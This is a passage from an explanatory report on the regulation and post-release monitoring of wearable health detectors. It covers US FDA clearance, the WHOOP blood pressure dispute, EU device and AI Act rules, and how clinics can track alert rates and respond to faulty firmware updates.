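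These figures are a poor guide to wearable detectors because they cover all medical AI, and 78% of the devices are for radiology, where software mostly reads scans. Cardiovascular devices are closer to the subject, and 12 of the 126 (9.5%) had a registered trial, compared with three of the 1,059 radiology devices (0.3%).

The count is probably too low. Abulibdeh and colleagues found the trials through identifiers in the FDA's summaries of its decisions, so they probably missed trials that independent researchers started after a device was cleared, as happened with EQUAL. Companies may also have unpublished studies. A device without an outcome trial may still help patients, but a hospital deciding whether to buy it has no public result to consult.

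Abulibdeh and colleagues propose that devices undergo outcome trials with at least 2,000 patients after clearance. If half of the patients in usual care returned to hospital within six months, as in Tele-HF, a trial of that size could probably detect a fall to 44%. It would be far too small for rarer outcomes such as stroke, since LOOP enrolled three times as many people and still did not establish whether finding AF prevented strokes.

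## Approval, and checking a detector in use

A company can sell a medical detector in the United States without showing that it helps patients, because the FDA's most common form of review compares a new product with an older one. Some faults appear only once the detector is in use, so someone has to keep checking it after release.

### What US clearance establishes

Most detectors reach the US market through a review called 510(k), in which the manufacturer must show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. Both products must have the same intended use. If the new one works differently, the manufacturer must also supply evidence that it is as safe and effective as the old one. A new kind of product with low or moderate risk goes through a different review, called De Novo. Manufacturers can then use it as the comparison for later products in 510(k) reviews.

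*Samsung Launches Upgraded Sleep Apnea Detection on Galaxy Ring and Watch* (Pennic, 2026) describes two FDA reviews of Samsung's sleep apnoea feature. The original watch feature, which gave a yes-or-no result, passed a De Novo review in February 2024. In July 2026, the FDA used the 510(k) process to clear an upgrade that estimates breathing disruptions per hour and also works on a ring.

Clearance applies to a stated use by stated users, and it does not guarantee high accuracy. Apple's hypertension feature could have met its sensitivity goal by finding only 30% of cases. Clearance rarely comes with proof of benefit, since only three of 1,357 AI devices had a trial whose main outcome mattered directly to patients. It also does not show that a particular clinic has enough nurses to answer the alerts.

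### Wellness products and the WHOOP dispute

Under US law, software is not a medical device if its purpose is to encourage a healthy lifestyle and it is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. The same optical sensor can therefore be part of a medical device or a wellness product, depending on the intended use of its readings.

In 2025, the fitness company WHOOP was selling Blood Pressure Insights, a feature that gave wearers of its band a daily blood pressure estimate. WHOOP considered this a wellness feature and had not asked for FDA clearance. The FDA rejected that view in a July warning letter, *WHOOP, Inc. MARCS-CMS 709755* (2025), arguing that a blood pressure estimate is inherently tied to the diagnosis of high or low blood pressure. Disclaimers did not change this, and there was evidence that some people were using the feature to monitor their hypertension.

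The FDA also described how a wrong estimate could cause harm. Someone with hypertension who sees falsely low readings may believe their blood pressure is normal. If a doctor then measures a high value, the doctor may attribute it to white coat hypertension, a high reading caused by nervousness about the appointment, and leave the disease untreated.

WHOOP refused to turn off its blood pressure feature, according to Bloomberg Law's *Whoop Refuses to Pull Blood Pressure Tool After FDA Warning* (2025). Five months later, the FDA changed its policy. The FDA's guidance *General Wellness* (2026), issued on January 6, lists a wrist-worn blood pressure estimator as an example of an acceptable wellness product.

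| Issue | Warning letter, July 2025 | Guidance, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating blood pressure | Makes the product a medical device | Allowed in a wellness product if the estimate is only for wellness use |
| Risk | Not low, because a wrong reading could delay treatment | Can be low if the sensor is non-invasive and the company has validated the values |
| Target ranges | A colour-coded gauge supported the FDA's view that the purpose was medical | Ranges are allowed, but diagnostic thresholds are not |
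| "Medical-grade" claims | The FDA quoted one from WHOOP's website | Such a claim rules out wellness status |

In June 2026, the FDA closed the case with a letter, *WHOOP, Inc. MARCS-CMS 709755* (2026), stating that it does not intend to enforce the device rules against the feature as WHOOP had modified it. The decision does not cover other products or later changes to this one, and it is not a finding that the estimates are accurate.

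The guidance accepts a manufacturer's own tests as validation and sets no limit on the size of the error. SGB Online reports that WHOOP trained its model on more than 32,000 sleep sessions from over 11,000 members and checked the results against clinical readings. A wearer cannot tell from the size of the training set how often an estimate is wrong by, say, 10 mm Hg.

A falsely low reading can reassure someone whatever the label says, so the danger that the FDA described in 2025 remains. The FDA also does not intend to enforce its rules on premarket review, labelling, manufacturing quality or injury reporting for wellness products. A wellness product may suggest seeing a health professional, but it must not name a disease, call a reading abnormal or send continuing alerts to manage a condition, so the wearer may get a vaguer warning.

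### What a buyer can learn about Google's Blood Pressure Trends

Google's Blood Pressure Trends feature gives wearers a monthly report that may warn of high blood pressure. Boxall (2026), in *I like Google Health's biggest features of 2026*, notes that Google describes the feature as backed by clinical research. According to the small print, it is only for general wellness and information and is not intended to diagnose any condition.

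A buyer can learn from this what the feature reports, how often it does so, and that it is not a cleared medical device. It mentions "clinical research" but does not give the sensitivity, the specificity, the reference standard or the share of wearers who got no result, and there is no FDA clearance summary to check for them. Google's researchers have published test results for a watch-based hypertension detector, but these apply to Blood Pressure Trends only if it uses the same algorithm and threshold.

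Apple's cleared hypertension feature is easier to judge because its sensitivity and specificity are public. Google's feature could still be more accurate.

Pennic reports that Samsung's cleared feature uses blood oxygen, PPG and movement sensors, has a minimum age of 18, and requires two valid nights of data within ten days. Results by skin tone would also be useful to a buyer with dark skin, because sleep tests based on blood oxygen have found fewer breathing events in Black participants.

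### US rules on security and algorithm updates

Since March 2023, US law has required manufacturers to include security information when they ask the FDA to clear or approve a device that can connect to the internet. They must have a plan for finding and fixing flaws after release, including a way for outsiders to report them. They must also provide patches, urgently for critical flaws, and list every software component in the device. If the manufacturer shares this list, a hospital can check whether a newly discovered flaw affects its equipment.

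The law applies to new submissions, so it would not have removed the Contec monitors already at patients' bedsides. Hospitals can still own older equipment that never met these requirements.

A manufacturer normally needs a new FDA review before making an algorithm change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, the law has let the FDA authorise some changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the intended changes, the tests each one must pass, and the risks and benefits. For example, a company might plan to retrain an AF detector on data from a new watch, and to release it only if sensitivity stays above 90% and specificity above 98% in every skin-tone group.

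Such a plan depends on tests that an inadequate detector can pass by luck. Suppose a retrained detector is slightly too inaccurate but has a 10% chance of passing. If the company tries ten equally poor versions and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. The plan should therefore limit the number of attempts or require new test patients.

Makers of wellness products can usually change an algorithm without asking the FDA or telling users. *Technical, Regulatory, Economic, and Trust Issues Preventing Successful Integration of Sensors* gives the example of a study that uses a wearable to estimate when women ovulate. If an update changed the assumed menstrual cycle from 28 days to 30, the estimates would shift, and the researchers could not tell why.

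### European rules

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation puts most software for diagnosis or monitoring in class IIa or higher, which means an independent organisation, called a notified body, must assess it before sale. Software that monitors vital signs is in the stricter class IIb if a change in them could put the patient in immediate danger. Manufacturers must also track how their devices perform after release. As in the United States, software intended only for lifestyle or wellbeing is not a medical device.

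The EU's AI Act adds a second set of requirements for AI devices that a notified body must assess. It classes these devices as high-risk and sets rules for their training data, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. It also requires protection against corrupted training data and adversarial examples.

These high-risk requirements do not apply yet. An amendment dated July 8, 2026 postponed their start for medical devices, which had been set for August 2, 2027. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives the new date as August 2, 2028. The requirements start earlier, on December 2, 2027, for high-risk uses on a separate list, which includes software for triaging emergency patients. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards for companies to follow. By October 2026, only one standard had appeared, and it covered quality management.

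Medical device companies had wanted more than a delay. The trade association MedTech Europe (2026) complained that industrial AI had won an exemption while medical devices had not, and argued for applying the AI requirements through device law alone. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) also thinks device law can handle most of the concerns, but acknowledges that the AI Act deals more explicitly with training data and bias. The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), offers a partial compromise by letting the European Commission limit an AI Act requirement where device law already gives equivalent protection.

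A larger change is still going through the legislature. On December 16, 2025, the Commission proposed moving medical devices to a different part of the AI Act, according to Osborne Clarke, another law firm. Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* explains that the high-risk requirements would then apply to these devices only if the Commission adopted a further measure. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee kept most of the proposal. In late November, Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported that Parliament would vote in December. National governments must also agree, so the 2028 date still stood in early December 2026.

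### What to check after release

A clinic can notice many problems by tracking a few figures every week.

| Check | What to record | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Alert rate | Alerts per 100 patients per week | A change in the sensor, the software or the patients |
| Confirmed alerts | Share that a second test supports | More false alarms, or fewer patients with the illness |
| Missed cases | Illness found in people who had no alert | Falling sensitivity |
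| Missing data | Hours without usable readings, and why | Failing batteries, lost connections or patients too ill to wear the sensor |
| Patient groups | All of the above by age, sex, skin tone and illness | A failure that the average hides |
| Software versions | Version of the sensor, phone and detector software behind each reading | Which update came before a change |
| Security reports | New flaws, failed authentication checks and unexplained gaps | Readings that may be unsafe to use |

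The share of confirmed alerts can fall even if the detector works as well as before. In the earlier example, 50 of 1,000 people have AF, and the detector has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 96%. In the first round, 54% of its alerts are correct. Once doctors have diagnosed the 45 people it found, only five undiagnosed cases remain among the other 955. If the detector checks those 955 people again with the same accuracy, about 11% of its alerts will be correct.

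Missed cases are the hardest to count because nobody routinely tests people who had no alert. Suppose a clinic monitors 2,000 people and confirms AF in 45 of the 60 the detector flags. It then gives ECG patches to a random 200 of the other 1,940 and finds one more case. That suggests about ten missed cases overall and a sensitivity of 82%. But with only one case in the sample, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from about 46% to almost 100%. Clinics may need to pool their results to get a useful estimate.

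### When the alert rate doubles after an update

Suppose 1,000 patients at home wear a wristband that measures their resting pulse every morning. The detector alerts a nurse if a patient's pulse rises three standard deviations above their own baseline, at most once a week per patient. It normally raises 40 alerts a week. Then the manufacturer releases new firmware for the wristband, and the next week there are 80 alerts. Flu has also started to spread, so the increase could be due to the firmware, the flu or both.

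Only 600 wristbands have the update so far, so the clinic can compare the two versions. Both groups of patients had an alert rate of 4% the week before the update. The nurse also asks each flagged patient to check their pulse with a blood pressure monitor.

| | Week before, all 1,000 patients | Week after, 400 with old firmware | Week after, 600 with new firmware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 40 (4%) | 20 (5%) | 60 (10%) |
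| Second device also shows a raised pulse | 24 (2.4%) | 12 (3%) | 18 (3%) |
| Second device shows a normal pulse | 16 (1.6%) | 8 (2%) | 42 (7%) |

If everyone still had the old firmware, a rate of 5% would produce 50 alerts. About ten of the 40 extra alerts therefore come from flu or chance, and about 30 from the update. The difference of five percentage points between the two versions has a 95% confidence interval of roughly two to eight points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

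The second device's results support the same conclusion. A raised pulse is equally common in both groups, at 3%, but false alerts are more than three times as common with the new firmware.

A small error could cause this. If a patient's pulse normally varies with a standard deviation of 3 beats per minute, the alert limit is 9 beats above their average. New firmware that reads 2 beats too high lowers the real limit to 7 beats above average. If the daily readings are independent and normally distributed, the chance of a false alert in a week rises from about 0.9% to 6.7%.

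The clinic can look for such an error in the pulse readings. A firmware error would shift nearly everyone's readings by a similar amount on the day their wristband updated, whereas flu would raise some patients' readings by much more and leave most unchanged. This check works even if every wristband updates on the same night, leaving no group on the old firmware. A few volunteers could also wear two wristbands at once, one with each firmware version.

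Turning off the alerts would be a mistake, because 18 of the 60 patients flagged by the new firmware did have a raised pulse. The clinic should keep checking alerts with a second device, ask the manufacturer to pause the update, and start new baselines only after measuring the error. A baseline started earlier could record signs of a real illness as normal.

An update that made the wristband read 2 beats per minute too low would be more dangerous, because alerts would become rarer, nurses would have less work, and some sick patients would go unnoticed. A clinic should therefore investigate a sudden fall in alerts as carefully as a rise.

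### Who responds when a detector fails

Whoever receives the alert has to look after the patient first. The manufacturer then has to find the fault, correct it and warn other users. In the United States, a manufacturer that learns its device may have caused a death or serious injury must normally report it within 30 days. Hospitals have ten working days to report a death to both the FDA and the manufacturer, or a serious injury to the manufacturer. In the EU, manufacturers have up to 15 days to report a serious incident, or up to ten if someone has died.

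In home monitoring, the telehealth company also has to trace the readings through its servers. The contract should name the person who can stop an update or disconnect a device at night, because the clinic may be unable to do either.

If a clinic cannot trust its data, it should treat all readings from the affected devices or servers as unknown, including the normal ones. Patients who could deteriorate within hours need a new measurement first, with equipment that does not share the suspected fault. Calling 300 patients for ten minutes each would take 50 hours of staff time, or ten hours for five nurses. The clinic therefore needs to list its highest-risk patients in advance and keep a copy that it can open when the platform is down.

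Staff should save the original readings, software versions and message logs before anyone resets a device, because a reset can destroy the evidence needed to tell a fault from an attack. They should also mark the doubtful readings in patients' records and look for treatment decisions based on them, such as a change in insulin dose. Before relying on the system again, they should compare its readings with a trusted instrument on several patients.

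### How far people trust wearables

TechNews' *穿戴裝置越來越普及，醫療端卻無法充分利用收集的大量數據* (2026) describes a Yale analysis of three US surveys with 17,395 respondents, in which use of wearable health devices rose from 30.2% in 2020 to 41.1% in 2024. McNeal (2026), in *Everyone says they want to share wearable data with doctors*, reports that willingness to share the data fell over the same period and actual sharing stayed low. This is weak evidence that people distrust the readings, because they may also worry about privacy or have a doctor who doesn't want the data.

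Another survey was more positive. Many device owners share data with health-care providers, according to the investment firm Rock Health (Olsen, 2026, *More Americans own wearables, connected health devices*). The owners were typically healthier and wealthier than average, so their views may not match those of the patients who most need monitoring.

Patients are more likely to trust a device they believe is accurate, private and easy to understand, according to a 2025 review of 49 studies cited in MDLinx's *MAHA pushes wearables*. Trust in their health-care providers also made people more willing to share data. However, patients can be wrong about a device's accuracy, and many people struggle to interpret their readings. In a poll of 2,000 UK adults cited by Boxall, 60% had at some point looked at wearable data and not understood it. More than 60% searched online for answers, and 28% consulted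 a medical professional.

Boxall showed wearable data to several doctors, nurses and paramedics during recent appointments, and all of them called such devices unreliable. This is one person's experience, but a survey by the American Medical Association also found obstacles to using the data, including payment and the difficulty of fitting it into clinical work (Olsen, 2026, *Physicians’ wearable data use hampered by reimbursement, workflow barriers*). A doctor may therefore ignore an accurate reading because there is no time or system for dealing with it.
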